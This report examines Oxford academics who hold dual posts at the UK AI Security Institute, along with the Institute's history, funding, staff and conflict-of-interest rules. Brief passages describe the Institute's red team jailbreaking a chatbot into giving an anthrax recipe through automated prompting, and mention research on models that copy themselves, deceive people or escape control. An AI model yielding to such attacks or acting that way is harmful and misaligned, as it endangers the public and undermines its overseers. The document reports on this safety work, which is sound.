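# Oxford academics in the UK AI Security Institute and in government-backed AI safety science

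## The AI Security Institute and what independence means for its scientists

The AI Security Institute is a research body inside the UK government. Its staff test the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. They also advise ministers and officials on the risks and fund outside research into reducing them. Since September 2023, researchers from the University of Oxford have held senior posts in the Institute or its predecessor, and several kept their university jobs. Other Oxford academics have helped write the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, or have signed joint statements with other scientists.

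How independent the scientists are in these arrangements depends on whose influence one has in mind, what the Institute is, who funds it and who can direct it.

### From the Taskforce to the Institute

The Institute grew out of a meeting at Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the three executives, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026. His government set up a taskforce in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair it.

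On 7 September 2023 the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce (the Taskforce). In a progress report that day, the Taskforce argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests for dangerous capabilities, because otherwise the companies would be assessing their own models (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Neutrality was therefore part of the case for the Taskforce from the start. The same report announced the first Oxford appointment, the machine-learning researcher Yarin Gal, as research director.

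The UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Taskforce staff opened it by demonstrating what the models could do. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counted two results that mattered for his organisation. Nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release, and Sunak and his science secretary, Michelle Donelan, turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a longer-term body with a larger mission. The summit also agreed to commission what became the International AI Safety Report, for which the Institute supplied the secretariat. By February 2024 the staff had begun pre-deployment testing, in which developers give them access to models before release.

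The government changed the name once more on 14 February 2025, when "Safety" gave way to "Security".

| Date | Name | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | The government gave this name to the taskforce it had set up in DSIT earlier that year |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Sunak announced a longer-term body at the Bletchley summit |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute | The government renamed the Institute |
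| 22 July 2026 | AI Security Institute | The government announced its move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office |

### What the Institute does, and the powers it lacks

The Institute is known mostly for testing. Hogarth divided its early work into four areas. The first was misuse, where staff examined whether a model made it easier to develop a chemical or biological weapon or to attack a computer network. The second was societal impacts, where they studied how AI systems affected their users. The third was autonomous systems, where they examined whether a model acting with little supervision could copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful AI. The fourth was safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training and filters. By June 2026 the Institute also listed research on alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended) and control (how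 people can oversee systems that may not behave as intended).

The New York Times described a safeguards test in which four experts asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of anthrax. The chatbot refused, but when they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Xander Davies leads the Institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. His team had also recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The testers pass such results to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. According to the newspaper, they had found major gaps in every leading model they had tested.

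The advisory work can move quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. In November its directors wrote to Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since July. They told him that existing safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

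In June 2026, the Institute said its research grants totalled more than £15m. It also gives away some of its testing software, including a tool called Inspect, for other researchers to build on.

The Institute cannot regulate AI developers. Unlike a drug regulator, which can keep a medicine off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it works and is safe enough, it can neither approve nor ban a model, and a developer that dislikes its findings may release the model anyway. Its researchers also do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, according to the New York Times. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* described the Institute's agreements with developers as voluntary, and noted reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American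 review was complete. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent such access is.

The Institute's influence therefore depends on persuading developers to act on its findings and ministers to act on its advice. That influence may be growing. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, promised that the Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies. Such standards would have no legal force unless a government gave them any.

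### Money, staff and department

In June 2026 the Institute reported funding of £66m per financial year and priority access to more than £1.5bn of public computing capacity. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, put the government's 2025 award at £240m and the annual budget at about £66m. At that rate the award would last a little over three and a half years, so it presumably covered several years. The New York Times reported £360m in government backing without saying what period it covered.

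HM Treasury announced an additional £120m for the Institute on 24 October in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and Professional Security's *Budget comments* confirms that the sum was in the Budget. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers, so it should not be added to the £66m to get a new annual figure. The American counterpart gets about $10m a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press report that WSOC-TV carried as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

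The AI Security Institute claimed on its homepage in October 2026 to have over 100 technical employees, up from the single frontier AI researcher DSIT employed in June 2023. That number excludes the policy, operations and strategy teams, so the whole organisation must be larger. The New York Times gave a total of roughly 100 employees in May, but that probably covers only technical staff.

It is unclear which department houses the Institute now. On 22 July 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that other departments would take over DSIT's functions and that responsibility for the Institute "will move to the Cabinet Office", the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. The announcement gave no date for completing the transfer. By August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, a trade-press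 report on the arrival of Henry de Zoete as director, referred to DSIT as "now scrapped".

Yet the Institute still described itself as part of DSIT on its homepage in October, on its careers page in late November, and at the foot of the page introducing de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 30 November.

Website text is weak evidence, because organisations often leave it unchanged for months after a reorganisation. The careers page still named DSIT even after it had been revised to describe Gal as a former research director. Government announcements from the same period are better evidence. The Cabinet Office announced a change in the Institute's leadership on 23 September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October it announced a renewed agreement between the British and Canadian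 institutes, in *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*. On balance, the Institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, though the date the transfer formally took effect remains unclear.

The July reorganisation also created an "AI Taskforce" to drive the government's overall AI strategy. It is separate from the 2023 Taskforce, which became the Institute. Civil Service World reported in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) that Ollie Ilott, who had been director of the 2023 Taskforce, would run the new one.

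### Four kinds of independence

When people say a scientist is or is not independent, they often have different influences in mind. Four of these influences matter for the Institute and the academics who work with it.

Scientists are independent of the companies they test if they lose no money or career prospects by finding fault with a company's model. Hogarth, for example, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. The shares had created a conflict of interest, meaning that they could sway his official judgement whether or not they did. The sale cost him a large potential gain, since Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 the New York Times was reporting that it could soon be worth $900bn. But selling shares ends only a personal tie, and the Institute still needs Anthropic to give it access.

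Independence from ministers means being free to choose a subject, reach a conclusion and publish it without a politician's permission. The Institute's directors wrote its letter of November 2026 to brief the Prime Minister, and he asked them to publish it. This shows how close the two sides are, but nothing in it suggests that he influenced the contents. Ministers' control is also looser than an organisation chart would imply, since Hogarth had warned publicly in July that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Still, the Institute is part of a government department, and ministers answer to Parliament for what departments do.

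A scientist may also need independence from their own funders and colleagues. Suppose a professor on loan to the Institute had to judge a grant application from the laboratory next door at their university. No company or minister would be involved, and the professor might well judge it fairly, but an outsider would have reason to want someone else to do it.

Independence from a single school of thought, meaning the ability to doubt what one's colleagues take for granted, is harder to define. When the Institute opened, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, welcomed it because, he said, AI safety was "rife with wild speculations and methodologically dubious studies". If he was right, an institute that hired only from that field would bring in its speculation and dubious methods along with its expertise. Several of the Taskforce's first partners were groups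 devoted to catastrophic or society-wide risks, including ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety. But the partners also included the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, and a practising family doctor sat on the advisory board.

A scientist can easily have one of these and lack another. LeCun, for example, stood well outside the circle of safety researchers he was criticising, but he was at the time chief AI scientist at Meta, which develops advanced models of its own.

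In September 2023, Gal held a dual post, meaning a government role alongside a university position. He had kept his associate professorship at Oxford when he joined the Taskforce, so he had a career that no minister could end. However, DSIT's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy covered his government work, and DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for the Taskforce. He also still had colleagues at Oxford, some of whom might one day want government funding or a job in a government laboratory. A dual post can therefore make a scientist more independent of ministers but less independent of colleagues, even if no one has done anything wrong.

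Many of the Institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for government jobs that pay at most £145,000 outside the senior ranks, so companies have little influence over them through salary. But full-time members of the red team work for a government department and can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. An Oxford professor with no government role could avoid both constraints by studying an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run and alter it. If the Institute funded the study, the professor still wouldn't need permission to test the model, but would have a funder to consider when writing up a result that embarrassed the Institute.

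## The Oxford researchers who took posts and the terms they held them on

Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield are the two clear cases of Oxford academics who kept university jobs while serving as research directors at the Institute. Several younger researchers worked there while studying for a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. They had an Oxford affiliation and usually an Oxford supervisor, but no university job to return to. Others, including the Institute's former chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had finished their Oxford degrees before they joined.

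| Person | Tie to Oxford | Role at the Institute or its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Associate professor and college tutor | Research director from September 2023, later expert adviser |
| Chris Summerfield | Professor and college fellow | Research director from January 2024 |
| Xander Davies | DPhil student since 2024 | Leader of the red team |
| Kobi Hackenburg | DPhil student | Leader of research on AI persuasion |
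| Oliver Sourbut | DPhil student from 2022 | Former researcher on loss of control |
| Ben Bucknall | DPhil student | Former technical adviser |
| Jade Leung | DPhil graduate, 2019 | Chief technology officer until September 2026, then vice-chair |
| Keno Juchems | Doctoral graduate | Research engineer and engineering lead from 2025 |

### Yarin Gal

Gal runs the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML). He is also tutorial fellow in computer science at Christ Church, an Oxford college, a post that involves teaching undergraduates. He is best known for Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods that let a neural network estimate how uncertain it is about its answers. That work won him a place on MIT Technology Review's 2019 list of European innovators under 35, according to Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*.

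Gal continued teaching after he joined the government. His University of Oxford page lists a course on uncertainty in deep learning from 2023–24, the academic year that began within weeks of his appointment to the Taskforce. In the July 2026 version of the page, he wrote that he had founded the Safeguards team while research director. He described himself as an expert adviser to the Institute and the directorship as a past role.

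Neither Gal nor the Institute gives a date for the change. He remained a research director after the Taskforce became the Institute in November 2023, although he calls himself a former research director of the Taskforce. An old staff list, AI Security Institute's *AISI Team*, has three research directors: Gal, Summerfield and Geoffrey Irving, who later became chief scientist. For a time, then, two of the three were Oxford professors. Summerfield was appointed in January 2024, so Gal was presumably still a director at that point.

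The latest dated evidence that Gal was still in the job comes from August 2025. Christ Church's *Professor Gal and colleagues make major advance in open-source AI safety* gives his position as "a Research Director" at the Institute, and the college's shorter notice of the same research, *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025), is dated 19 August. Eight days later the Institute advertised for a research director and named Safeguards as one of the teams the new director might run. The advert also offered two other teams and invited candidates to propose new ones, so the Institute could have been expanding rather than looking for Gal's successor.

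A later job advert is similarly ambiguous. By December 2025 the Institute (AISI) was telling applicants that Davies led the safeguards team and that Irving and Gal advised it. This fits Gal's present role as an adviser, but AISI used the same word for Irving, who was chief scientist, so "advised" may have meant only senior oversight.

The Institute's own website was inconsistent in 2026. In May, AI Security Institute's *Yarin Gal*, a profile page, still gave his title as "Research Director", but it also still had a banner announcing the Institute's February 2025 name change, which suggests that nobody had revised the page for some time. In June, AI Security Institute's *About* named Summerfield as research director and left Gal out. By November, AI Security Institute's *Careers* called Gal a former research director. The change therefore most likely happened between late August 2025 and July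 2026.

Gal kept his Oxford job throughout. He called himself Professor of Machine Learning in July 2026, while his University of Oxford departmental profile, *Yarin Gal*, listed him as associate professor in September. The discrepancy probably means little, since Oxford's associate professors commonly use the title "Professor".

### Chris Summerfield

Wadham College made Summerfield's appointment public on 23 January 2024 in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). He was already Professor of Cognitive Neuroscience at Oxford and a fellow of Wadham. His university group studies how people learn and make decisions. It uses artificial neural networks both as theories of human learning and as tools, for example to help people cooperate.

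At the Institute he leads work on societal impacts. His teams study how people might use AI to manipulate others, commit crimes or destabilise a society, and monitor how people use AI in practice. Wadham gave misinformation and effects on mental health as examples of what the Institute would examine. Testing for such effects requires experiments on people as well as on models, so a psychologist's training is useful.

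Summerfield had also worked in industry, as a research scientist at DeepMind from 2010 to 2023. The Institute now tests DeepMind's models. His projects there included using AI to design fair ways of redistributing resources and to help people who disagreed find common ground. He left the company at most a little over a year, and possibly only a few weeks, before Wadham announced his government appointment.

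He was still a research director in June 2026, when the Institute listed him among its leaders. In November, University of Oxford's *Christopher Summerfield* still listed him as a professor, Wadham fellow and research director, but it used the name "UK AI Safety Institute" for his government employer, which was 21 months out of date. The page would probably not have been updated if he had resigned either. There is no sign that he has left, so it's reasonable to treat him as still in post, but with less confidence than for June.

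### Institute staff with Oxford doctorates in progress

Davies took the government job before he went to Oxford. According to OATML's *Xander Davies*, he was on the Institute's founding team and started his doctorate in 2024, with Gal and Sadie Creese, a professor of cybersecurity, as joint supervisors. Gal has also advised Davies's team at the Institute. Davies had earlier studied computer science at Harvard, where he founded a student group on AI safety.

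Gal says he founded the Institute's Safeguards team, while his Oxford group credits Davies with founding and leading the "adversarial ML team (Safeguards Analysis)". Adversarial machine learning (ML) is the kind of work the red team does. The two accounts could both be true if Gal set up the programme as research director and Davies built the team that carried out the attacks. *Xander Davies*, a profile from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, describes Davies as both safeguards team lead and head of the red teaming group, so the names seem to have changed over time.

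When The Indian Express published *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in May 2026, Davies was 25 and leading the Institute's red team while still working towards a doctorate. He had chosen the Institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Combining the two roles is less unusual in this field than in most, and Davies had been attacking frontier models for the government since before he enrolled.

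Kobi Hackenburg leads the Institute's research on AI persuasion, studying how far conversation with a model can change what people think. According to *Kobi Hackenburg* (2026), a profile from the Berlin science foundation Falling Walls, Hackenburg was completing an Oxford doctorate on a Clarendon scholarship, the university's main award for graduate students. Hackenburg is also a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics. The profile's heading lists only Oxford, but the biography beneath it makes the government role clear.

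Oliver Sourbut wrote in his profile, *Oliver Sourbut*, that he was starting a PhD in AI at Oxford in 2022, after working as a data scientist and software engineer. He later joined the Institute's work on autonomous systems while he was a doctoral student at Hertford College, but he has since left. At the Institute he modelled and tested for loss of control, the risk that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. His Oxford research was on the related problem of how to oversee AI agents and keep groups of them safe. He now works at the Future of Life Foundation, which develops ideas for a good future with AI, according to MATS's biography, *Oliver Sourbut (Oly)*. He still talks to officials at DSIT and the Foreign Office, and to parliamentarians, about AI governance. The biography refers to his Oxford research in the past tense but does not state whether he completed the degree.

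Ben Bucknall had a looser arrangement with the Institute, as a technical adviser. His MATS profile, *Benjamin Bucknall*, describes him as a DPhil student in engineering science who held that role "until recently". He is also an affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the university. His advisory role and degree probably overlapped, though the profile gives no dates for either.

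Whether these people joined Oxford or the Institute first matters for any claim that the university supplies the government with staff. Sourbut went from Oxford to the Institute, but Davies went the other way. Hackenburg's profile doesn't show which came first.

### Jade Leung and others who only trained at Oxford

Leung was a Rhodes scholar and completed a DPhil in AI governance at Oxford in 2019, according to *Jade Leung*, her profile on the OECD's AI policy website. She was also the first head of research and partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI credits her with helping to found it and still lists her as an affiliate in its own profile, *Jade Leung*. GovAI left Oxford in 2021, so the affiliation is no longer an Oxford one.

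She went on to lead governance work at OpenAI and then became the Institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, also made her his AI adviser, so she held two posts at once, both in government. Markson (2025) wrote in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she would split her time between Downing Street and the Institute and report to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary.

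On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would step back from both jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of the Institute and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, which is in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World. She was also to take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University.

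Juchems's path was more typical of an Oxford graduate. He studied how people make decisions under risk for his doctorate in neuroscience, then joined a start-up that built diagnostic and therapeutic tools. He came to the Institute in 2025, according to platform.coop's *Keno Juchems*, and has worked there on the psychological safety of AI and on automating research. That biography gives no indication that he still has a job at Oxford. Counting him or Leung among Oxford academics in government would overstate the university's presence, although both may well know people there.

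### Time, pay and contracts

The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025), an advert of 27 August, is the fullest public description of a research director's terms. The new director would run Safeguards, Control, or Cyber and Autonomous Systems, or build a team of their own. They would set the team's direction, train its junior researchers and help decide which questions the whole Institute should study. They would also deal with AI companies, national security agencies and allied governments. The Institute evidently had professors in mind, since it asked for a record of leading research teams either in industry or "as an academic lab director".

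Candidates had to spend at least three days a week in the London office and stay for at least 12 months. The advert offered hybrid working, so a full-time director might have spent the other two days on Institute work at home rather than at a university. A professor who wanted to keep a laboratory and a teaching load would have had to negotiate shorter hours with the Institute, time off from the university, or perhaps both.

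The Institute also said it might be able to support secondments. In a secondment, an employer lends someone to another organisation for a limited period but normally remains their employer, and may keep paying their salary and recover the cost from the host. A seconded professor could spend most of the week in Whitehall while staying on Oxford's payroll. Someone with a direct government contract would have two employers, and someone on a consulting contract might not be a civil servant. On its careers page, the Institute mentions secondments and consulting contracts as alternatives to full-time employment and warns that benefits may differ.

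Pay for senior technical staff generally started at £105,000, and the AI Security Institute was willing to pay a research director more than the usual £145,000 maximum. Successful candidates needed a criminal record check and basic security clearance, and some posts required higher clearance. The Institute also promises staff money for external collaborations and opportunities to publish and work with outside researchers, which are attractive terms for academics because their careers depend on publishing.

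Gal and Summerfield took up their posts well before this advert, possibly on different terms. The announcements of their appointments don't give their hours, pay or type of contract. It's also unclear whether Gal's current advisory role is paid or how much time it takes.

The government brought people in on several different terms in 2023, so there is no reason to assume that Summerfield's matched Gal's. When the Frontier AI Taskforce announced Gal's appointment, it also said that David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, would help plan its research in the weeks before the Bletchley summit. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways of governing new technology, came on secondment. Nitarshan Rajkumar, DSIT's only frontier AI researcher that June, had paused his PhD to take the job.

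More such posts may follow. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was again inviting expressions of interest from potential research directors.

### Rules on outside interests

DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy, which covers interests people hold while working for the government, applied to everyone the Taskforce appointed, not only Gal. The Taskforce said in its first progress report that appointees would also be subject to the standard business appointment rules, which cover later jobs, "when their term comes to an end". It didn't explain what the policy or the rules required, but general civil service practice is well established.

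Civil servants have to tell their department about outside interests that could affect their work, and they need permission for outside employment that could do the same. Managers can allow the interest, keep the person away from certain decisions or require them to give up the interest. A professor might declare research grants, paid consultancy, shares in a spin-out company and any students applying for jobs at the Institute. Keeping a university post does not breach such a policy, and the government announced that Gal would keep his.

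Research directors who are civil servants must also follow the Civil Service Code, which the 2025 advert cites as the standard of behaviour for the job. The Code forbids officials from using their position, or information they gain through it, to further private interests. For instance, an academic who saw a company's unreleased model could not pass the details to a start-up they held shares in.

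DSIT's policy may no longer apply. If the Institute's staff have moved to the Cabinet Office along with responsibility for the Institute, they presumably now make their declarations there. The obligation is likely to be much the same, but different managers would decide how to act on each declaration.

The business appointment rules are meant to stop officials from favouring a future employer while in government, or from exploiting inside knowledge and contacts after they leave. For up to two years after leaving, civil servants may need approval before they take an outside job. The government can make them wait before they start or forbid them to lobby their old colleagues for a time. The rules are stricter for senior officials.

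These rules fit someone who leaves the Institute for an AI company much better than they fit a professor with a dual post. Gal had been at Oxford throughout, so when he gave up the directorship he had no new university job that needed approval. He also stayed on as an adviser, so his government service may not have formally ended. The rules could matter much more if he took a job at a company whose models the Institute had tested.

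The rules could have applied to Sourbut in the ordinary way because he moved to an outside organisation, but the extent would have depended on his grade and contract. Leung took up her Hoover fellowship while keeping government roles, so it looks more like an interest to declare and manage during service than a job after leaving.

Oxford also requires academic staff to get approval for substantial outside appointments and to declare interests that might conflict with their university duties. A research director would therefore normally make declarations to both the government and the university. The government is concerned with whether a professor's Oxford ties could affect official decisions. Oxford's concern is partly the reverse, that the government job could influence university decisions, but also that it could take too much time from teaching and research.

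Doctoral students fall largely outside Oxford's rules for academic staff because they are not university employees. Davies, for example, is on the Institute's staff and would declare his Oxford ties there. At Oxford, any concern about a student's outside work would usually go first to the supervisor. Davies's supervisor is Gal, who would have his own ties to the Institute to declare.

Very little about individual declarations of interests is public. The government and the two colleges disclosed the professors' double affiliations, and the Cabinet Office disclosed Leung's fellowship. But neither their announcements nor the Institute's staff and careers pages include a declaration of interests or list any decisions that Gal, Summerfield or Leung would stay out of. Departments usually collect such declarations internally, so this isn't evidence that anyone failed to declare an interest. It does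 mean that outsiders can't check how Oxford or the Institute handled the professors' overlapping roles.

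## The case for dual posts

The government let Gal and Summerfield keep their university jobs while it was struggling to hire anyone who understood frontier AI. The case for this arrangement is that government had too few experts, that companies should not be the only judges of their own models, that some of the scientists government needed would not give up a university career, and that a scientist who still does research has better judgment than one who has stopped. Hogarth argued for the first two points in his progress reports. He left the last two unstated, although they are the obvious reasons to take on a research director who was staying at Oxford.

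### The shortage of experts in government

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had roughly 1,500 civil servants. Its only frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field. A month earlier Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said of AI that there was nobody in government "who could get it right". Hogarth quoted him in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report and replied that this could not be true if society was to cope with the pace of AI. That is a weak reply, since something can be necessary and still not happen, but Hogarth did start hiring the people Schmidt thought were missing. Ministers also admitted that AI had caught them unprepared. In the foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), they compared the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet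 satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States.

Hogarth measured his progress by the total number of years his researchers had worked on frontier AI. In February 2024 he called this figure the Institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator.

| Date | Technical researchers | Summed years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | Not reported | Over 50 |
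| October 2023 | Not reported | 150 |
| January 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not reported |
| June 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Not reported |

The combined years of experience show that the Taskforce quickly recruited people who already knew the field. If the January total covered only the 23 researchers, they averaged about seven years each, which is a lot in a field this young.

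Total years of experience is a poor measure of how much work the team could do, though. Ten people with one year's experience each have the same total as one person with ten years, but they can run many more tests. The total also grows without any hiring. A team of 23 gains nearly four years of experience every two months, which could account for about a fifth of the increase between November and January. Hogarth also didn't explain what counted as frontier experience.

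Combined years of experience is an especially misleading measure for dual posts because it ignores hours worked. A professor with a decade of experience presumably added ten years to the total whether he came in one day a week or five. By May 2024, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, Hogarth gave the number of researchers and no longer mentioned their combined years.

The shortage was plainly real in June 2023, but it becomes a weaker argument for dual posts as it eases, and an organisation with more than 100 technical staff needs part-time help less than an organisation with one. The shortage seems to have lasted longest at senior levels. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* in 2024 that every part of AI safety was short of staff, but that the shortage was worst in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. Two years later he was still appealing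 for someone of research-director rank to do his job. Professors who run laboratories are among the few people with that kind of experience, so the shortage argument has held up better for research directors than for the staff they lead.

### The need for testers outside the companies

Hogarth warned that developers would be "marking their own homework" if testing were left to them. Sunak was still using the phrase in 2026, when he told the New York Times that the marking was a job for democratic institutions.

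Before the Institute existed, outsiders could already do some safety testing of this kind without government backing. The non-profit ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test, before release, whether their models could copy themselves and adapt. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) therefore overstates slightly in saying that such testing was possible only inside companies with a market incentive to carry on whatever the results.

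Leung gave TIME a different reason for involving the state. She wanted the pivotal decisions about AI to be made by a public-interest body that genuinely represented people, and she thought only governments had the legitimacy to make them. A non-profit can find faults in a model, but it has no electoral mandate to decide what should be done about them.

Irving came to a similar view from leading safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He thought most people in the companies meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution. Safety research in a company makes models safer but also speeds up AI progress as a whole. Irving believed the arguments for doing this research were often correct, but still found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

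Some evidence suggests that state testers have been useful. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, has called the Institute's work "world-leading".

This is a reason to have capable testers with no commercial stake in the result, but a full-time civil servant can meet that description as well as an Oxford academic can.

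### Whether professors would have left their universities

Only the premise about university careers bears on dual posts, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In its second report, of October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce said that persuading leading researchers to join the government had been its hardest challenge. Pay for machine-learning researchers had risen sharply, and the best companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote.

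The rivals he meant in that passage were companies, not universities, and several people left them outright for the mission. Leung took a big pay cut to leave OpenAI, according to TIME's profile *Jade Leung*. The Taskforce's first recruits included researchers with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft. Irving joined seven months after a potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar, in July 2023, that they might get some good people but would perhaps never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving".

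This history shows that the government could hire a leading scientist full-time, but also that when Gal joined in September 2023, even people sympathetic to the Taskforce doubted that this was possible. So taking a well-known professor on whatever terms he would accept was reasonable then.

Irving gave up salary when he left industry, but a scientist with his record could expect to be able to return. A professor who resigns loses a permanent post that may not come up again, and leaves behind a research group and doctoral students halfway through their theses. Unpaid leave would protect the post, just as Rajkumar kept his place by pausing his PhD, but the students would still need a supervisor.

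It is plausible that professors in general would turn down a full-time government job, but neither Gal nor Summerfield has said publicly that he would have, so this remains unproven for them.

### Whether active researchers judge better

The argument for scientists continuing to do research is that knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. In October 2023 the Taskforce expected that, within months, a handful of companies would finish training models that could be significantly better than any then available. A scientist who stopped doing research then might have given good advice for about a year before finding that the systems worked differently from the ones they knew.

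Irving's second essay, *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave, helps explain why advice of this kind is difficult. Developers broadly agree on how criminals might misuse a model for biological attacks and have defences in place, so the Institute's staff can try to break them. Loss of control is harder because experts disagree about whether and how it might happen. When the Institute began research on controlling AI systems, no developer had defences for staff to test, so they had to run games in which one team invented defences and another attacked them. Judging whether the results apply to a real system requires someone who knows how researchers design these experiments and how they go wrong.

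But a scientist can stay active in research without a university post. Irving worked full-time for the Institute and did research there, mainly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

His experience also gives some support to the opposite view. He estimated that at first about 80% of his technical advice was on a narrow subject, safety cases, and 20% was on everything else. By the end the proportions had reversed, because he was dividing his time among most of the Institute's research teams. A chief scientist should probably work that way, but it leaves less time for any one problem. Doctoral students need detailed help with particular experiments, which makes it harder for a professor to drift away from research entirely, but they also take up time that the government might have wanted.

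Nobody appears to have compared the advice of professors in dual posts with that of full-time staff, and a fair comparison would be hard with so few people. The case for dual posts rests on a sensible guess about how expertise lasts.

### Irving's change of mind

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls it "a bad take" to have assumed that most of the research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which had the best access to frontier models and could work at the largest scale. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise policymakers.

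He still thinks companies are the easiest place for some work, such as full-scale training runs or studies that need complete access to the internals of the most advanced models. But he had mistakenly treated that work as the important part of the field. Companies favour projects that only they can do, and he thought this, along with their culture and some groupthink, had confined their safety research to a fairly narrow set of strategies. Those strategies may not be enough, so he wants many independent organisations to try others.

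He considers the Institute one such organisation. He wrote that some of its work is good because the Institute belongs to the government, and some because it is an independent research body full of talented people. "Independent" here means independent of AI companies, since the Institute is not formally independent of ministers.

Irving's conclusion supports the case for universities more than the case for dual posts. If the field needs more research outside companies, taking a professor out of a laboratory is a loss, and a dual post reduces that loss. But keeping professors in their laboratories and having other people work for the government would also fit his conclusion. He didn't discuss dual posts, though his own next move resembles one, since he planned to found a non-profit for alignment research and keep advising the Institute.

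### Full-time, short-term and outside help

Irving was employed full-time at the Institute but stayed no longer than the professors, who kept their university jobs. He started in April 2024 and announced his departure about two years later, for family reasons. Gal was a research director for nearly two years or more, and Summerfield had held the same title for almost two and a half by June 2026. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign that keeping a university job made the professors leave sooner. Even Rajkumar, whom Hogarth had praised as a model of public service, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

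David Krueger, the Cambridge academic who helped plan the Taskforce's research before the Bletchley summit, served in what Computer Weekly called a consultative role. After about six months he returned to academic work and advocacy. *David Krueger*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funds his chair, lists him at the University of Montreal and says he aims to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, partly through public outreach and advocacy. A civil servant could not campaign so freely. Six months was long enough for Krueger to help design a research programme, but he couldn't stay to correct it when the first results came in.

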